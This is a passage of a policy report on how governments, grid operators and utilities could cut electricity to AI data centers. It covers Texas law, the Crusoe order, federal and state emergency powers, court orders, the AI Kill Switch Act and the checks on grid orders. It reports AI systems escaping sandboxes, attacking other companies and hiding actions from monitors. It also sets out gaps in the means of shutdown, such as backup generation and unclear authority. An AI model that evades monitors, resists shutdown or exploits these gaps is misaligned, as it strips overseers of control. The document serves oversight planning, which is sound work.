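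| Conditions on sharing an existing power plant's connection | New sites above 75 MW, with some exceptions | The state commission decides case by case | The state commission decides case by case |
| Paid, voluntary reductions | Sites of at least 75 MW that sign up | ERCOT calls on the customers it is paying | At least 24 hours |

The statute's load-shedding clause has no minimum size. The 75 MW figure applies to the paid program and is the default for the commission's connection standards, but accounts of the law often confuse these provisions. Utility Dive, for example, wrote in its coverage of the signing that mandatory disconnection applied to loads of 75 MW or more. Commission chairman Thomas Gleeson favored a 75 MW threshold while the rules were being written, according to Inside Climate News. A planner at a new 40 MW site on the transmission grid should still ask the utility whether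 the site is exempt.

Misunderstanding the 24-hour notice is more dangerous. Data center companies lobbied for a day's warning before ERCOT could cut their grid power, but the enacted law requires it only for the voluntary program. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the warning matters for that program because the equipment is sensitive and worth billions. A shift engineer who believes that every order comes with a day's notice could easily mistake a real emergency call for a hoax.

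The backup clause shows most clearly that the law is meant to relieve the grid. A customer can obey the order by starting its own generators and keeping its computers running, which relieves the grid as much as shutting them down would.

A severe shortage in Texas would go roughly like this. As reserves fall, ERCOT calls on the generators, batteries and customers it pays to help, and warns large sites with backup that it may need them. Once it has used nearly all of that paid help, it can direct utilities to make those sites start their generators or cut demand. If the shortage continues, ERCOT orders load shedding and each utility decides how to cut its share. The utility's control room opens breakers, including those for newer customers on the transmission grid, and talks to the customers first if there is time. Much of this happens by telephone, with the recipient reading the instruction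 back. When supply recovers, ERCOT tells the utilities how much load they can reconnect.

### The rules in late 2026

The legislature left most of the details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's utilities and oversees ERCOT. The commission has handled them in separate proceedings. It adopted its connection standards for large loads on September 18, 2026, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The final version dropped a non-refundable fee proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) put the proposed fee at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site.

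Senate Bill 6's disclosure requirements are more useful for emergency planning. The law itself requires large sites to tell the utility about their backup generators, and the utility must pass this information on to ERCOT. Under the March draft, sites would report the fuel source, any limits on running hours and the time needed to reach full output. These facts would also help someone plan a complete shutdown, but they wouldn't give the utility any power to stop the generators.

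In July the commission also approved "ride-through" rules, covered in DiGangi's *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (2026). Ride-through means staying connected during a brief disturbance, which the Virginia data centers failed to do in 2024. Texas therefore wants data centers to stay connected through a fault and disconnect on command, both of which make the grid easier to run.

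The paid program was moving more slowly. In *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*, written in late 2025, Perkins Coie expected the commission to begin defining the program's rule in January 2026 and adopt it later that year.

In August, Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect, and ERCOT put off the next stage of its connection process until the audit was done. The queue had reached 474 GW, according to DiGangi, though many of those projects will probably never be built. The load-shedding clause applies only to customers that connect after 2025, so any delay to new connections also delays when it will cover much of the state's computing.

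### The Crusoe order

In late July 2026 the commission applied the law to a planned AI data center in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. The developer, Crusoe, wanted to put the 260 MW site behind the same grid connection as Goodnight Wind, a wind farm that can produce 265.5 MW. Google was a partner in the project. Crusoe had already arranged to put a 265 MW data center behind that connection, and an order in April required that first site to disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes in an emergency. During the July case, Crusoe transferred the new site to Ensign.

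White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* gives the fullest account of the dispute. ERCOT wanted the second data center to meet the same 30-minute requirement, which would have brought the total that could be ordered off to 525.5 MW. The companies called this double-counting because the wind farm could never supply more than 265.5 MW. ERCOT replied that the companies' approach would let developers pair huge data centers with token power plants and exempt most of the demand from its orders.

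The commission sided with ERCOT because of how the site is wired. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW during a shortage and only the first data center shuts down. The second can use all 200 MW before any of it reaches the public grid, and may draw another 60 MW from the grid. If both shut down, the grid receives the full 200 MW. The condition's legal purpose was to make the wind farm's output available to everyone else, so exempting one data center would have defeated it.

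Under the order, the data center must disconnect fully from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes, without compensation, when ERCOT instructs it to during a transmission emergency. ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' advance notice "when practicable". Utility Dive's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026) adds that the data center's operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes, and that the requirement includes physically opening a breaker if necessary.

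Crusoe objected that shutting down in 30 minutes would cause hardware failures across groups of servers and possibly data loss. The commission answered that the grid's needs came first and that Crusoe had voluntarily accepted those risks in return for a faster connection. White & Case's account doesn't suggest that the commission rejected Crusoe's claim about the damage.

This order is a useful precedent because it settles any argument about shutting down the site's expensive hardware before an emergency begins. Its conditions also bind future owners, although the commission must review them after three to five years. However, the order covers only emergencies on the transmission system, so ERCOT couldn't invoke it if the AI at the site were misbehaving while plenty of power was available.

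The order may even make such sites harder to switch off. Chris Talley of the company GridTracker wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that the arrangement "now essentially requires full backup capacity", and later told Utility Dive that this meant enough to run off the grid for a meaningful time. Talley called this an untested assumption, but others expect something similar. White & Case thinks mandatory shutdowns could encourage long-duration storage and private grids, and Perkins Coie had already seen developers adding on-site generation and batteries to keep operating. The wider Goodnight site has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. They are not part of the arrangement with the wind farm, but they could more than power both data centers if someone connected them.

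The control room that contacts a Texas data center may also depend on which rule applies. Under the backup clause, ERCOT directs the utility, which then deals with the customer. Under the Crusoe order, the duty begins with ERCOT's own instruction. The site operator should find out beforehand who will call in each case, so that staff don't reject a real order because it came from a company they weren't expecting.

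Other regions are trying to get similar cooperation by offering faster connections. *Rulemakers play catch-up as data centers multiply* (Plautz, 2025) describes a plan by Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for parts of 14 central states, to finish its study of a new large load in 90 days if the customer agrees to cut demand when the grid needs it. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Plautz that companies understood the reason for the Texas disconnection power but had "deep concerns" that someone might use it without enough thought.

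### Unpaid bills, hazards and broken agreements

Outside a grid emergency, a utility can disconnect a customer only for a reason specific to that customer. State rules and the utility's tariff (its published terms of service) list the permitted reasons. Texas's general rule for utilities is fairly typical.

| Ground | Example | Notice in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Faulty equipment that could injure someone | None needed while the danger lasts |
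| Non-payment | An overdue bill | Written notice, with at least 10 days before disconnection |
| Breach of the service rules | Equipment that interferes with other customers' supply | A reasonable attempt to notify the customer and a reasonable chance to fix the problem |
| Unauthorized use | Tampering with the meter | None needed |

In the parts of Texas with retail competition, the company that bills the customer doesn't own the wires. If the bill goes unpaid, that company asks the utility that does own them to disconnect the customer, and the utility carries out the request. A data center's contract may change the notice periods, because the strongest protections are for households and small businesses, while large customers can negotiate. Large customers also usually have lawyers who will dispute a notice long before the power is cut.

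A utility can disconnect a customer quickly only when there is electrical or physical danger. An AI system that was breaking into hospital networks would be dangerous, but not in this sense, because the wires, transformers and meter would all be working properly. A utility that stretched the safety clause to cover it would take on an enormous legal risk in a subject it has no expertise in. Some tariffs also let a utility disconnect a customer when a public authority orders it, but someone with the legal power to give that order must do so first.

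Great Britain has a similar process for unpaid bills. Under the Electricity Act 1989, a supplier can generally disconnect a customer who has not paid within 28 days of a written demand, provided it gives at least seven working days' notice. As in Texas, this is far too slow to use in an emergency.

### Great Britain and Ireland

Britain has one grid operator, the National Energy System Operator. Under the industry's Grid Code, it can instruct the regional network companies to reduce demand, either by lowering the voltage slightly or by disconnecting customers. As in the United States, automatic relays act first if the frequency collapses. In August 2019, the relays cut off about 1.1 million customers after a lightning strike and the near-simultaneous loss of two large power stations. They disconnected whole blocks of the network and could not keep a hospital connected while cutting off a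 house on the same circuit.

For a shortage lasting days, ministers can bring in a separate emergency code with a published rota, under which lettered blocks of customers take turns losing power for three hours. Essential sites can apply for protection, but they generally need a dedicated circuit, since otherwise the network company would have to leave all their neighbors on too. The government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024. This means officials focus mostly on keeping them running, but it doesn't exempt them from disconnection.

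Data centers used about 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the country's energy regulator told the grid companies to consider, for each new data center, whether it could generate enough power to match its demand and reduce its use of the grid on request. EirGrid, the national grid operator, also has a procedure for requiring large users to cut demand before it disconnects homes.

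The regulator went further in December 2025, with a policy requiring new data centers to provide generation or storage that matches their demand, on site or nearby. The Irish approach is therefore close to the Texan one. It makes data centers easier to disconnect from the public grid in a shortage, and it increases the number that may be able to run without the grid.

### Cutting off one site and leaving its neighbors on

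A utility can probably disconnect most large AI campuses individually. A site drawing hundreds of megawatts normally has its own substation, or at least its own breakers on the transmission system, so the utility can cut its power without disconnecting the surrounding homes. Under the load-shedding clause of Texas's Senate Bill 6, a utility must have a protocol for curtailing a new transmission-voltage customer's load before that customer connects, and any equipment the protocol needs must already be in place.

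Smaller and older data centers may be harder to disconnect. A building in a city may share a distribution circuit with offices, homes or a clinic. The utility can still isolate the building if its connection has its own switch, but may have to send a crew to operate it, as the Strasbourg utility did at first. Opening the whole circuit from the control room would be faster but would also cut power to the neighbors. Many data centers also have two utility feeds, sometimes from different substations, and an order that mentions only one will leave the other live.

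At a shared connection like Goodnight's, cutting power where the site meets the public grid would disconnect the wind farm along with the data centers, during a shortage when ERCOT needs the farm's output. The utility or site operator would have to open a breaker on the data centers' side instead.

In a colocation building, the utility can usually disconnect only the whole building, so cutting grid power to the hall where one tenant runs its AI also cuts it to every other tenant.

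Even a cleanly isolated site can disturb the voltage for its neighbors, as the second wave of transfers in Virginia in July 2026 showed. Before opening the breaker, a utility with time to plan can ask the site to reduce its demand in steps. This requires the site operator to cooperate, and in an AI emergency the operator may be the person refusing to shut down.

Utilities don't generally publish which breakers serve which customers, for good security reasons. A planner would need to ask a site's utility which breakers would have to open to disconnect it, whether the control room can open all of them remotely, and who else would lose power.

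## Governments and courts: who may lawfully order a shutdown

A utility asked to disconnect a data center because of its software would want a lawful order it could cite afterwards. In the United States, few, if any, officials could issue one quickly. In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues considered what would happen if the country had to stop an escaped system tomorrow by cutting its power, and concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law."

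Their conclusion covers only an AI that no company can or will stop, running in a US data center that someone could in principle find. They leave out people who misuse an AI and systems that merely malfunction, because in both cases the authorities can order the AI's owner to act. They also leave out controls on the model itself and anything outside US territory.

Officials would have to adapt powers that legislators and courts developed for other emergencies. The times in this table are rough best-case estimates, because there is no public record of anyone using these powers to stop an AI by cutting its electricity.

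| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Best-case speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an electricity emergency | Energy Secretary | About a day | Covers supplying power and doesn't mention cutting it off |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | An attack on the grid, or imminent danger of one | President, then Energy Secretary | Unknown | The order must protect the grid |
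| Temporary restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm | Federal judge | Hours to days | Somebody needs a legal claim against a known party |
| Search and seizure warrant | Probable cause to link the property to a crime | Federal magistrate judge | Hours | Agents must know which building and which servers |
| State emergency powers | Disaster or extreme peril in the state | Governor | About a day | Stops at the state line |

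### Section 202(c) and the 2026 backup orders

Section 202(c) applies during a war, or when the Energy Secretary finds an emergency caused by a jump in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The Secretary can then order temporary connections between power systems, and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency. The Secretary does not have to give notice or hold a hearing first. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

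The Energy Department has generally used this authority to let power plants run at full output during heat waves and cold snaps, without the usual pollution limits. In January 2026, during a large storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began applying it to customers' equipment as well, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. The new orders let a grid operator direct data centers and other large users to run on their own backup generators. Between May and late July, the department gave this permission six times, counting extensions, to PJM and Southwest Power Pool.

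PJM came closest to using the authority in early July, when demand on its system set a record. It warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, but didn't need them to. In late July, both grid operators said they had not yet used the authority.

It is unclear whether either has used it since. The department was still issuing these orders in September, and it can do so quickly. According to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Due to Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), PJM applied on September 16, ahead of hot weather and planned transmission outages, and the department issued the order the next day. The order ran through September 18 and allowed PJM to call on backup generation as a last resort, either just before declaring the highest level of power shortage or during one. PJM could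 have the owners of transmission and distribution lines help carry out the order.

So a cabinet secretary can already send orders to a data center through the grid operator and, if necessary, the utility. But the orders are to start the backup generators, so the computers keep running, as they would under the Texas backup clause. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, which it treats as extra supply.

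PJM is also proposing a registry of its large users, showing where they are and whether they brought their own power supply to the grid. In an emergency, PJM could force those that hadn't to switch to backup power or use less. The registry would partly help with one problem that Colgan and colleagues identify, physically locating the AI. Officials could see where the large buildings are, but not whose model is running in each one.

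### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. The President must first sign a written finding that there is a "grid security emergency". The Energy Secretary can then issue any emergency orders needed to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid. As with section 202(c), the Secretary can skip notice and a hearing, but should consult the industry and other authorities if there is time. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue it if the emergency continues.

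These orders can apply to NERC, its regional bodies, and any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. That plainly includes the utility that owns a large data center's transmission connection. The word "user" may also cover the data center itself, although no court appears to have ruled on this.

The difficulty is how the emergency is defined. A cyberattack qualifies only if a malicious electronic act could disrupt the devices or networks the grid depends on and the resulting disruption seriously harms the grid's reliability, or if there is imminent danger of both. An AI that had broken into the control systems of several utilities might meet this definition, but one that was stealing money from hospitals would not, however much damage it did.

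Even then, the government's lawyers would have to argue that software can commit a "malicious act" when no human intended one. They would probably say that Congress cared about the effect on the grid, not the attacker's state of mind. They might well win, but the argument is untested.

### What a judge can order

Colgan and colleagues expect a shutdown against a company's will to go through the courts. A court order can apply to the people inside the building as well as the utility.

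The fastest civil remedy is a temporary restraining order. Under the federal rules, a judge can issue one without hearing from the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once, for up to another 14. After that, the party seeking the order needs a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other side. A restraining order binds the parties, their staff and anyone actively working with them who has been told of it. A utility that isn't a party may dispute whether the order covers it, so the safest course is to name the utility as a party.

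The party asking for the order also needs a legal claim. A company whose systems the AI has entered could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which allows injunctions as well as damages. The Justice Department can seek injunctions against ongoing fraud, and a state attorney general could argue that the site is a public nuisance. These claims may be weaker against a landlord who has only supplied electricity to a tenant.

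Courts have authorized action to stop harmful software before. In April 2011, the Justice Department obtained warrants for the five servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers and stole banking details from them. It also obtained a restraining order that let it run a substitute server and send the infected computers a command to stop the program. A month earlier, Microsoft had used a civil case to take down the spam network Rustock. US marshals and Microsoft staff went to hosting companies in seven cities, where they seized servers and had the network's connections cut.

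These cases show that a judge will authorize people to enter data centers and take machines offline because of what the software is doing. But Microsoft filed its Rustock suit under seal more than a month before the operation, and the preparation depended on secrecy. Neither Coreflood nor Rustock could read the news or persuade a hosting company's staff to wait for a second opinion.

A warrant can be quicker, because federal agents can apply to a magistrate judge by telephone. It can cover property used to commit a crime, but it must describe the place and the things to be seized, so agents again have to find the right servers. The courts also allow officers to enter without a warrant if lives are in immediate danger.

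Seizing equipment in a shared data center can harm other customers. In April 2009, the FBI raided Core IP Networks, a colocation company in Dallas, and took customers' equipment along with the company's own. Its chief executive said that about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data.

Agents would probably need help from the site's electricians. Under the All Writs Act of 1789, federal courts can order third parties to assist. The Supreme Court upheld such an order in 1977 against a telephone company that didn't want to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The power has limits, which a determined company can use to delay compliance. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple fought the order, and the dispute was still unresolved six weeks later when the FBI got into the phone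 another way.

Ordinary litigation is slower still. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, including one on the AI company Hugging Face that had happened by July. Bonta aims to hold OpenAI legally responsible, but the suit came about four months too late to stop that attack.

### State governors

Governors have some of the broadest emergency powers in the country. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when people or property in the state face extreme peril, and it lists "cyberterrorism" as a possible cause. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay. Texas law counts a "cybersecurity event" as a possible disaster and lets the governor commandeer property to cope with a disaster.

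A governor could plausibly use these powers to take over a data center's switchgear for a day. The owner would sue, and a court would have to decide whether commandeering a building to turn it off counts as using it. Geography is the bigger limit, because these laws protect people in the state. If an AI in a Texas data center were harming hospitals in Ohio, Ohio's governor would have no authority over the building, and the governor of Texas would have no in-state emergency to justify seizing it.

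Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) points out this mismatch in its coverage of the white paper. Power grid rules weren't made for cases where something happening in one computing facility can hurt people thousands of miles away.

### The case that existing powers are enough

The strongest contrary reading starts with the words "other causes" in section 202(c). On this view, Congress deliberately left the list of emergencies open and told the Secretary to use judgment. The power to direct the "delivery" of electricity would include directing it away from a dangerous customer. The 2026 orders support this argument by showing that the department already believes its authority extends beyond the utility to customer-owned equipment.

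There are several good arguments against this. Every action the section lists is a way of getting electricity to people, and cutting off a customer isn't among them. The department's regulations describe the emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. A court would probably read "other causes" to mean other causes of a shortage, because the phrase ends a list of such causes. The backup orders fit that reading, since they free up power for everyone else.

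Section 215A gives officials a better argument, at least in the white paper's scenario, where the AI has broken into utilities as well as hospitals. The President could find that an attack on the grid was imminent, and the Secretary could order the local utility to open its breaker. Meanwhile, the FBI could get a warrant for the building by telephone and have the site's staff stop the backup generators. If everyone cooperated and knew where to go, cutting both power supplies might take less than a day.

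A day is fast for a federal court, but it counts as "swiftly" only if the AI can't copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Officials might also act first and defend themselves in court later. Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency threatening civilization, but they don't rest their argument on such a case. President Harry Truman acted first in April 1952, when he had the government seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court didn't rule the seizure unlawful until June, and the government held the mills for much of the time in between.

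If an order's legality is doubtful, the utility's lawyers will want to read it first, which can delay a genuine order. An unusual order is also harder to tell from a forgery, because nobody in the control room has seen a real one to compare it with.

The government has already shut down AI models without cutting their power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) states that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The shutdown went through Anthropic, which still controlled the models.

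The white paper is probably right that no US official has clear authority to cut a site's electricity because of what an AI is doing there. It is less convincing as a prediction that officials couldn't get the electricity cut within a day, particularly if the AI had attacked the grid or the site operator was willing to help. Colgan and colleagues say that several uncertainties qualify their analysis, and they propose a research agenda to resolve them. The legal questions on that agenda will be hard to settle in advance, because courts normally decide such questions only after someone has used the disputed authority.

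### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House to give the federal government clearer shutdown authority. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off its AI. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

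The bill applies only to companies that meet three conditions. A company must operate a covered AI system, or a product that includes one. It must offer the system to others, for example as an online service. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

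Four kinds of event would allow the Secretary to issue an order, provided they happened outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
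- Loss of control, meaning that the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

The first of these doesn't specify who must commit the sabotage, so a manager who told staff to ignore a genuine shutdown order might trigger the Secretary's power just as the AI would.

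The Secretary must determine that one of these events "has occurred". Supporters sometimes describe the bill more broadly. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk, but in the part about the shutdown capabilities that companies should maintain. The difference may not matter much in practice, because an AI hiding something from its monitors counts as one of these events even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

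The exception for testing is harder to judge. Lieu's office cites an incident in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol escaped its testing sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of testing the exception covers, as taking place in a controlled environment. An AI that has broken into another company is arguably no longer in a controlled environment, but a developer's lawyers could say that the test was still running.

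An order must be proportionate to the incident. It can require the company to stop running the model, cut off all users or particular accounts, or shut the system down completely. As soon as practicable, the company must save the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as possible, and confirm compliance. Homeland Security must then check that the company has complied, using an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection.

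The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile, which is sensible for an emergency, since an appeal that suspended the order would make it useless. But a company hit by a mistaken order could be offline for a week before the Secretary's deadline to answer. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it.

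Under the bill, a company that ignores an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million per day, compared with up to $2 million per day for other violations. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million per day from its AI, so the higher penalty is nearly 15 times its daily AI revenue. But a developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more than $20 million per day. It might decide that paying is cheaper than stopping, although the Attorney General could then sue. The government can impose the penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing.

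### A bill about models, not electricity

The bill doesn't mention electricity, utilities or generators. Its emergency orders go to the company that operates the model, which would stop it with software. On Colgan and colleagues' ladder, that is shutting down the model, three rungs before a grid cut. Even if the company can't stop the model, the bill doesn't let the Secretary order the landlord to shut down the building or the utility to disconnect it.

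The bill would probably not cover the white paper's scenario. The firm running the rogue agent is mid-sized, so it is unlikely to earn $500 million from the technology. The developer that licensed the original model may well earn that much, but it can't control the adapted copy or the hardware. Homeland Security could widen the definitions by rule, though it would have to do so before the emergency. The bill may also miss a powerful model that a developer uses only internally, because it covers only companies that make the technology available to others.

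The requirement to save records could conflict with a sudden power cut. The weights would normally survive on storage drives, but some evidence of what the AI was doing might exist only in the servers' memory, which is erased when the power goes off. A planner would want clear instructions to save that evidence before the shutdown if there is time, and to give priority to stopping the system if there isn't.

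Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals generally focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act does somewhat better, since it requires companies to maintain the means to stop their models and requires the government to check that they obeyed, but the criticism still applies to cutting electricity.

### California's plan

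California has moved further than Congress, but its shutdown power was also still a proposal in late 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI oversight on September 18 and five days later named four outside experts to advise on it. According to his announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), one idea under consideration was to require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models.

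The recommendations released on November 18 go further. They would require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut them down in an emergency, and would let state officials order them to do so. Officials could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story in the Lost Coast Outpost. The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The Kill Switch Act would still allow 15 days, which is a long time when a system might need to be stopped the same day.

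Other parts of the plan would help officials decide whether an emergency is real. The state would license independent auditors and could assign them to companies, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. Rif Saurous, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. That pressure could discourage an auditor from giving a warning that would lead to a shutdown order.

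Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Gavin Newsom as governor of California, promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He plans to start after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

California has an advantage over most states because several leading AI companies are based there. An order to a company in San Francisco could make it stop a model running in Georgia or Texas, but an order to cut electricity would reach only data centers in California. The state's plan therefore adds little if the developer has lost control of the model.

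### Other proposals in the United States

Congress also has broader bills before it. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates from March. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a separate bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. These bills would restrict what companies may build, which might make an emergency less likely, but a moratorium is different from a power to stop a particular system at a given time.

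A more modest idea may be easier to carry out. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* suggests that cities add a binding clause to a data center's energy approval, reserving the right to reduce or temporarily cut its power in a citywide emergency such as a heat wave. Cities might need to arrange this with the utility or the state commission. The purpose is to keep residents supplied with power, as in Texas, where Crusoe accepted a shutdown condition in return for a faster connection.

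The same idea could apply beyond heat waves. An approval could list an AI emergency as a trigger, specify who may declare one, and cover the generators as well as the utility feed. The site operator would have agreed to these terms in advance, so there would be less to dispute during an emergency. The terms would mostly not apply to existing sites, because the city has already approved them.

### Britain refuses

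In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposal for a similar power. Members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). One of them, Lord Clement-Jones, argued that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect a rogue system physically or digitally (hronika.info, 2026, *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel later backed a similar proposal in the House of Commons. The power could have extended to a whole data center as a last resort, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*.

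The Cabinet Office replied on September 11 that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). According to a BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that cutting off a dangerous model in Britain achieves little when people in other countries can still run it or build another like it.

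Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had some sympathy for this. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that he thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless AI companies and the wider infrastructure were part of it. Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal at that point.

The government has a good argument against blocking access to a model that runs in Virginia. The argument is weaker against a power to shut down a data center in Britain, where the dangerous copy might be running. That power would be decisive in some emergencies, but the government's published reason addresses only those in which it would be useless.

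UK ministers may be able to order a shutdown under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy supplies or communications. They can use the regulations to requisition property and prohibit activities. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. No government used this power in the Act's first twenty years, including during the pandemic, so a minister who used it against a data center would have little precedent to follow.

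### Who should hold the power

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act give different reasons why the government needs it. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI thinks the state must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security, and calls the bill a first step toward dealing with the risk of human extinction. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to settle the question before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust AI agents with more important work if somebody can reliably stop them. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though the poll question, as described, did not cover which official should control it.

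Governor Newsom argues that California should act because the federal government is not using its own power. In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), he accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". He also asked Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum.

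Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act addresses the first question fairly well by naming one official. It is vaguer on the other two because its definition of loss of control could cover anything from an AI that takes over a power station to one that quietly changes a setting. Some security specialists also object that a central shutdown power would itself be a target for attackers.

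Giving the power to several authorities would make it harder for one reluctant or compromised official to block a shutdown. But a company might then receive conflicting orders from Homeland Security, the state of California and a federal judge at once. Neither the bill nor the published accounts of California's plan explain whose order would prevail. The bill requires a company to confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out an order, but doesn't specify how the company should verify that the order came from the Secretary.

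## How each link checks that an order is real

Anyone who receives an order to cut power to a data center has to check separately that they have understood it, that the sender is who they claim to be, and that the sender has the authority to give it. An employee at a utility might recognize the voice of a colleague at the grid operator and write down every word correctly, but the order could still be one that the grid operator has no authority to give, such as cutting off a data center because of its software while the grid is healthy.

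Published rules are most detailed about understanding. On identity, they mainly control who can get into the room an order comes from.

### Repeating the order back

Grid control rooms guard against misunderstanding with three-part communication. Suppose a transmission operator wants a utility to open breaker 15 at a substation. The transmission operator gives the instruction, the utility's operator repeats it, and the transmission operator confirms that the repetition is right. If the utility's operator repeats "50", the transmission operator notices and gives the instruction again. If nobody answers, or the utility's operator still doesn't understand, the transmission operator has to try something else.

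NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017) requires that when one person gives another a spoken Operating Instruction, the recipient repeat it back, though not necessarily word for word. Companies must also write down their communication rules, including when to state the time and what to call shared equipment, and train their operators before they give or receive instructions. Reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities must check at least once a year whether their staff follow the rules and whether the rules work.

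When a message goes to many companies at once, they can't all repeat it back, so the sender only has to confirm that at least one of them received it. Grid operators can do more, such as calling a roll, but a genuine order could fail at a utility that missed the message.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, adopted this one in April 2015. FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards* lists the predefined protocols, training and annual assessment among the standard's benefits. FERC (2015) also noted that both the person issuing the instruction and the person receiving it must use three-part communication.

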